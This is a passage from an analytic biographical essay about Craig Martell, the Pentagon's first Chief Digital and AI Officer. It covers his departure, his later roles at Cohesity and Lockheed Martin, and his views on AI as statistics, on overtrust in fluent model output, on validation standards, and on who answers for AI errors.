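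Martell was not solely to blame for the late charter. It was due on 1 June 2022, five days before he started, and officials attributed the delay to the number of offices that had to agree and to a staff shortage in another part of the department. The office replied that it had been following written guidance for the strategy all along, and it settled that complaint by giving the inspector general a final version.

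### Departure and the office after Martell

Martell's planned departure became public in mid-March 2024. DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon’s first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart* gave his last day as 15 April, and Gallagher repeated that date at the hearing, but other accounts give 31 March or early April. His successor, Radha Plumb, previously a senior weapons-buying official, took over on 8 or 9 April, so Martell may have handed over the post before his formal last day.

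Martell gave no public reason for leaving. In a statement to DefenseScoop, he said he and Hicks had agreed early on that setting up the office meant creating a strategy, plans to deliver it and a structure to support those plans. "These were achieved", he said. The strategy did exist, but the claim about structure is harder to accept because two months after his departure, the office still had no charter and other officials were unsure what it was responsible for.

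The department closed Task Force Lima in December 2024 and set up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed up the use of generative AI. Plumb left the following month, when the administration changed. DefenseScoop later reported that the office had lost senior leaders and technical staff under the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. In August 2025 the department placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

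CJADC2 continued, with some of the same problems. In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) found progress in sharing information with allies. But the Air Force, which was developing the connections between US commands and partner networks, had no clear standard for judging when even a first version was ready.

Cameron Stanley was chief of the office by 2026, according to the CDAO leadership page. CDAO's *Kaydee James* page lists the office's main programmes as the War Data Platform, the Maven Smart System and a group of "pace-setting projects".

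The department's staff also had GenAI.mil, a generative AI service for the whole organisation. Michael said that it could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, and another official had a short-staffed team use it for one such report. The number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020 (Fortune, 2026). Drafting these reports is the kind of back-office work that Task Force Lima had found most promising. The time saved depends on how long staff spend checking the draft.

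## Cohesity, Lockheed Martin and Martell's view of AI as statistics

Martell returned to industry about a month after leaving the Pentagon. Cohesity (2024), which sells software for backing up and protecting companies' data, announced him as its chief technology officer on 13 May 2024. His job was to shape the company's technical vision, plan its products and promote its AI publicly. One product, Cohesity Gaia, answers questions about a company's backed-up files using retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. Two months before the announcement, Martell had told Congress that this method was one of the few uses of language models that companies knew how to measure.

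Cohesity merged with Veritas's data-protection business on 10 December 2024, and Cohesity (2024) reported that the combined company had more than 12,000 customers. Martell then became chief AI officer, and the podcast Defense Tech Underground called him that on 1 May 2025. In that role he oversaw how the company developed AI and built it into its products.

Lockheed Martin made Martell vice president and chief technology officer from 23 June 2025, reporting to John Clark, the senior vice president for technology and strategic innovation. According to the Council on Competitiveness's *Meet the Council*, Martell is responsible for the company's technology strategy, its spending on internal research, its laboratories abroad and its work on new military concepts. The council still listed him in May 2026, so he probably held the post in December, though no later source confirms it. Mike Baylor,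 the chief digital and AI officer, runs the company's AI work rather than Martell.

After three months at Lockheed, Martell told a panel in Dallas that he was too new to set out the company's priorities, but he did describe the job. He said soldiers often have to use a system that one or two changes would have made far better, and he wanted Lockheed to take "that phone call from the future" while it could still change the design.

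### Statistics at scale

Martell's opinions about AI mostly follow from his account of how it works. In late 2023 he told SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* that all AI is "counting the past to predict the future". At the Dallas panel on 13 September 2025, which Schick published in full in *AI is not Magical Pixie Dust*, he said that linear regression is AI and that deep learning is a variant of logistic regression with billions of variables.

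Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum. A ride company might estimate a driver's arrival in minutes as 1 + 2 × miles + 0.5 × traffic lights. The computer chooses the three numbers that best fit past trips. A driver three miles and four lights away should take nine minutes. Logistic regression turns such a sum, *z*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^–*z*). A sum of 0 gives 50 per cent and a sum of 2 gives 88 per cent. A neural network computes many weighted sums, puts each result through a similar formula and feeds them into further sums. The last step of a language model extends logistic regression from two outcomes to every word or word fragment the model can produce.

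So Martell is right about the components, but the word "variant" leaves out what the extra layers add. With two yes/no inputs, a network with one more layer can learn the rule "one or the other but not both", which logistic regression cannot. We can therefore infer little about what the larger model can do from the fact that both are statistics.

The account is more useful for predicting failure. Martell told the panel that models fail either because developers collect the wrong data or because they collect the right data and the world then changes. To illustrate the second cause, he used an example he had also given Congress, a model that distinguishes roads from cattle paths in aerial images but fails once bombs have left craters in the road. As early as May 2023, he had said that every model is "already stale" by the time a customer gets it.

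In the same talk he said that AI tools for labelling data "just don't work" and that human experts have to do it. This was too strong even judging by his own research, in which programs first labelled his chat corpus and people then corrected the labels.

Martell also concludes that AI is many tools and that nobody should judge it as one. He told the House Armed Services Committee on 22 March 2024 that it was "neither a panacea, nor is it a Pandora's box", and objected to the idea that whichever country gets it first wins. Representative Rich McCormick replied that China could cut off the supply of advanced chips by taking Taiwan. Martell agreed that hardware was a matter of national security. By January 2026 he thought that competition with China might depend on how well each side applied models, algorithms and chips to particular problems, and not at all on the technologies themselves.

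This is good advice for a buyer, because a model's error rate varies from task to task. But it describes the technology less well than it did in 2023. A general-purpose model can now draft a letter, write a program and prove a theorem, so improving one model can change many uses at once.

### Fluent text and misplaced trust

In May 2023 Martell told a conference in Baltimore that he was "scared to death" of how people might use ChatGPT. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* reports his worry that people might trust its answers too much when the provider had built in no safeguards and no way to check them, and that hostile states could use its persuasive text for disinformation. He asked the software vendors in the room to work on detecting AI-written text as well as producing it. Not everyone at the Pentagon shared his alarm. The day before, Lieutenant General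 Robert Skinner, who ran the agency responsible for its networks, had given a speech partly written by ChatGPT.

Martell explained the worry more fully on 11 August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. He said a language model can sound fluent just by predicting one word after another from a very large context. Humans "evolved to treat things that speak fluently as reasoning beings", he said, according to VentureBeat, and so are "duped by fluency". He also thought the pursuit of fluency leads to hallucinations, the false statements these models produce.

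WeLiveSecurity's *DEF CON 31 US DoD urges hackers to go and hack AI* (2023) reports that Martell had asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, and it answered that he was Stephen Baldwin's character in the film *The Usual Suspects*. Martell knew at once that this was wrong, but a stranger would have had to look it up.

DEF CON's programme entry for the talk, *Shall we play a game*, opens with a case from 1979, when a simulation convinced the North American air defence command that a Soviet nuclear attack was under way. No language model was involved, but the danger was similar because the display was realistic and people had reason to believe it. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the warning against satellites and radars, which were independent of the faulty display.

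### How much checking is enough

Martell said at DEF CON that people often want a language model most when they know least about the subject, which is also when they are worst at spotting its errors. Finding one false sentence in 30 paragraphs takes a lot of effort. At the March 2024 hearing he concluded from this that models should help experts do their jobs better, and that using them to let novices replace experts is dangerous.

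Matt Gaetz, a Republican on the subcommittee, disagreed. He saw many novices performing like experts with these tools, and he checked ChatGPT's answers with Claude, a rival model, and vice versa. Martell answered that he was "totally onboard" wherever people could easily check the output. The disagreement was partly about whether one model is a good check on another, and WeLiveSecurity reports that Martell argued against this in his DEF CON talk.

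Gaetz's method can help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one answer. If they learned the same errors from the same texts, both could be wrong on all ten, and may give the same wrong answers. The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* reports that Martell did want automatic checks. One such check would be a program that looks up a part number in a database, which doesn't rely on a language model.

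In his DEF CON talk, Martell also called for "acceptability conditions", or agreed limits on how often a model may be wrong in each use. For a soldier asking how to set up new equipment, he wanted "five nines", or 99.999 per cent of answers correct. If each step of a 20-step procedure is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the whole procedure is right only about 82 per cent of the time. At five nines per step, that rises to 99.98 per cent.

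To be 95 per cent confident that a model's error rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 answers in a row without a mistake. If, as Martell says, checking each answer takes an expert's effort, few organisations could run the test. His standard is reasonable for equipment that might explode, but in practice it rules out free-form answers from a language model unless users can check them against another source, such as the manual.

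He was more willing to accept uses where people would check the output anyway. In the SecurityWeek interview, he suggested first drafts, computer code and searches whose results a user can verify. Code is a weaker example than he implied. Compiling code into a form the machine can run catches syntax errors, but the program can still calculate the wrong thing.

For other uses Martell relies on human-machine teaming, in which a person works with the system and corrects it. In his own car, for example, he trusted the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and braked when it occasionally got too close. The lane-keeping was so bad that he had to intervene constantly. At the Dallas panel he described the Maven targeting software similarly. He said it might be right 60 per cent of the time, but it reaches that point much faster than a person could, and an expert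 then corrects it.

This makes the result depend heavily on the expert. If the system makes 100 judgements and 40 are wrong, an expert who catches nine in ten of the errors still misses four. That cuts the error rate from 40% to 4%, which is still far from five nines. An expert under fire may also have little time to check the system's output.

The Washington Times (2024) notes that Martell had previously told the paper it was no longer always possible to keep a human in the loop. When nobody is there to correct a system, it has to be tested beforehand. For Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, Martell's office was building a test environment where companies could try their software on the department's data and scenarios.

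### The Navier–Stokes proof

At the March 2024 hearing, Martell called the idea that AI would reason for people "way-overhyped". In January 2026 he told the SciTech Forum, a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), that in AI "there is no thinking, there is no cognition, there is no magic". At a summit in Washington, which Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) dates to 25 March that year, he still doubted that "statistics at scale" would yield "cognitive machines".

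On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents' computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

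If "no cognition" means that AI cannot solve hard new problems by a long chain of reasoning, the proof refutes it. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so the agents could not have copied the answer from a textbook. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, anyone would call turning a method into a complete proof reasoning if a person did it.

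Martell could reply that he is describing how the machine works, and that it remains a statistical model however good its results are. That position is consistent, and the proof can't settle whether anything in the machine thinks or understands. But it makes his claim much less useful. His audiences were soldiers, legislators and engineers deciding what to use AI for, and they would take "no cognition" as a warning about what it can't do. "Gathering data from the past" also describes these systems less accurately than it describes a tagger or an early chatbot. Developers now train models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, so a model can learn from solutions that no person wrote.

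The proof supports his argument about checking better. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its verdict doesn't depend on how fluent the proof is or where it came from, and it can reject thousands of failures with little computation. The agents needed only one correct proof, which the checker could identify. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be over 99.99 per cent.

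Few military uses are like this. Someone choosing which incoming missile to shoot at cannot try 10,000 answers and keep the one that works. Even in mathematics, people have to confirm that the computer checked the statement they meant to prove, including details such as the outside force. The result therefore weakens Martell's claim about what AI can do, but not most of his case for validation. It does count against any general rule that a person must check the output, because a machine checks the steps of a long proof more reliably than a person does.

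### Who answers for the errors

At SciTech, Martell said that industry had "punted the evaluation" of AI to its customers. According to Censer, the editor of *Aerospace America*, he said nobody would deliver an F-35 fighter and leave the customer to find out whether it works. In fact, the US military accepted hundreds of F-35s before the aircraft finished its operational tests in 2023. Aerospace America reports that at the same event Martell also told people learning to use AI tools that "the onus of the output is still our responsibility", which implies that users, and not only industry, are responsible for a system's mistakes.

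The two claims are compatible if each party is responsible for what it can know. Suppose a company sells software that finds vehicles in drone images and has tested it in a desert. The company can measure how many vehicles the software misses there and has a duty to tell the buyer. Only the commander knows that the next operation will be in a forest and what will happen if the software misses a vehicle. The company is at fault if the software's failure rate in the desert is twice what the company stated, while the commander is at fault for using it in the forest without a new test.

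Harder cases come after delivery, when the desert may change or the company may update the model so that the old test results no longer apply. Each side could then assume that the other was monitoring the system. At the March 2024 hearing, Martell proposed writing monitoring into the contract. That would work best if the contract also named who pays for retraining and who can order the system switched off.

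Martell now works for Lockheed Martin, which sells the systems he wants tested. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that its missile-defence software offered "AI driven, algorithmic shot selection", informed by thousands of simulations. The software could fail for the second reason Martell gives, because a real attack may differ from the simulated ones. The same month, Edwards (2026) reported in *Lockheed Martin, Saildrone Demonstrate USV Missile Launch* that a missile had been launched from an unmanned vessel during the naval exercise RIMPAC. Lockheed also sells other companies tools for building reliable AI through its Astris AI business, according to its *Leading Innovations in AI and Machine Learning*. In May it hosted two firms at its first AI Fight Club event, which tests AI agents in a large simulation (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

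Strict testing may also favour Lockheed over smaller rivals, which have fewer test facilities. At the Dallas panel, Martell said start-ups are fast where a 70 or 80 per cent solution will do, and that people who praise them never mention correctness. He admitted Lockheed could move faster on such products, but argued that some weapons, such as a mortar fired between a hospital and a school, have to be right from the start.

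It would be unfair to attribute his position to his employer, because he asked providers to build in safeguards and ways to validate answers in May 2023, when he had been a buyer for almost a year. A better test is whether Lockheed meets the standard he sets for the industry. Baylor (2026) writes in *No Small Task* that the company has a "rigorous testing and evaluation process" but gives no error rates or test results. Some of these are no doubt secret, and military customers may see them in private, but outsiders cannot check the company's claim without them.
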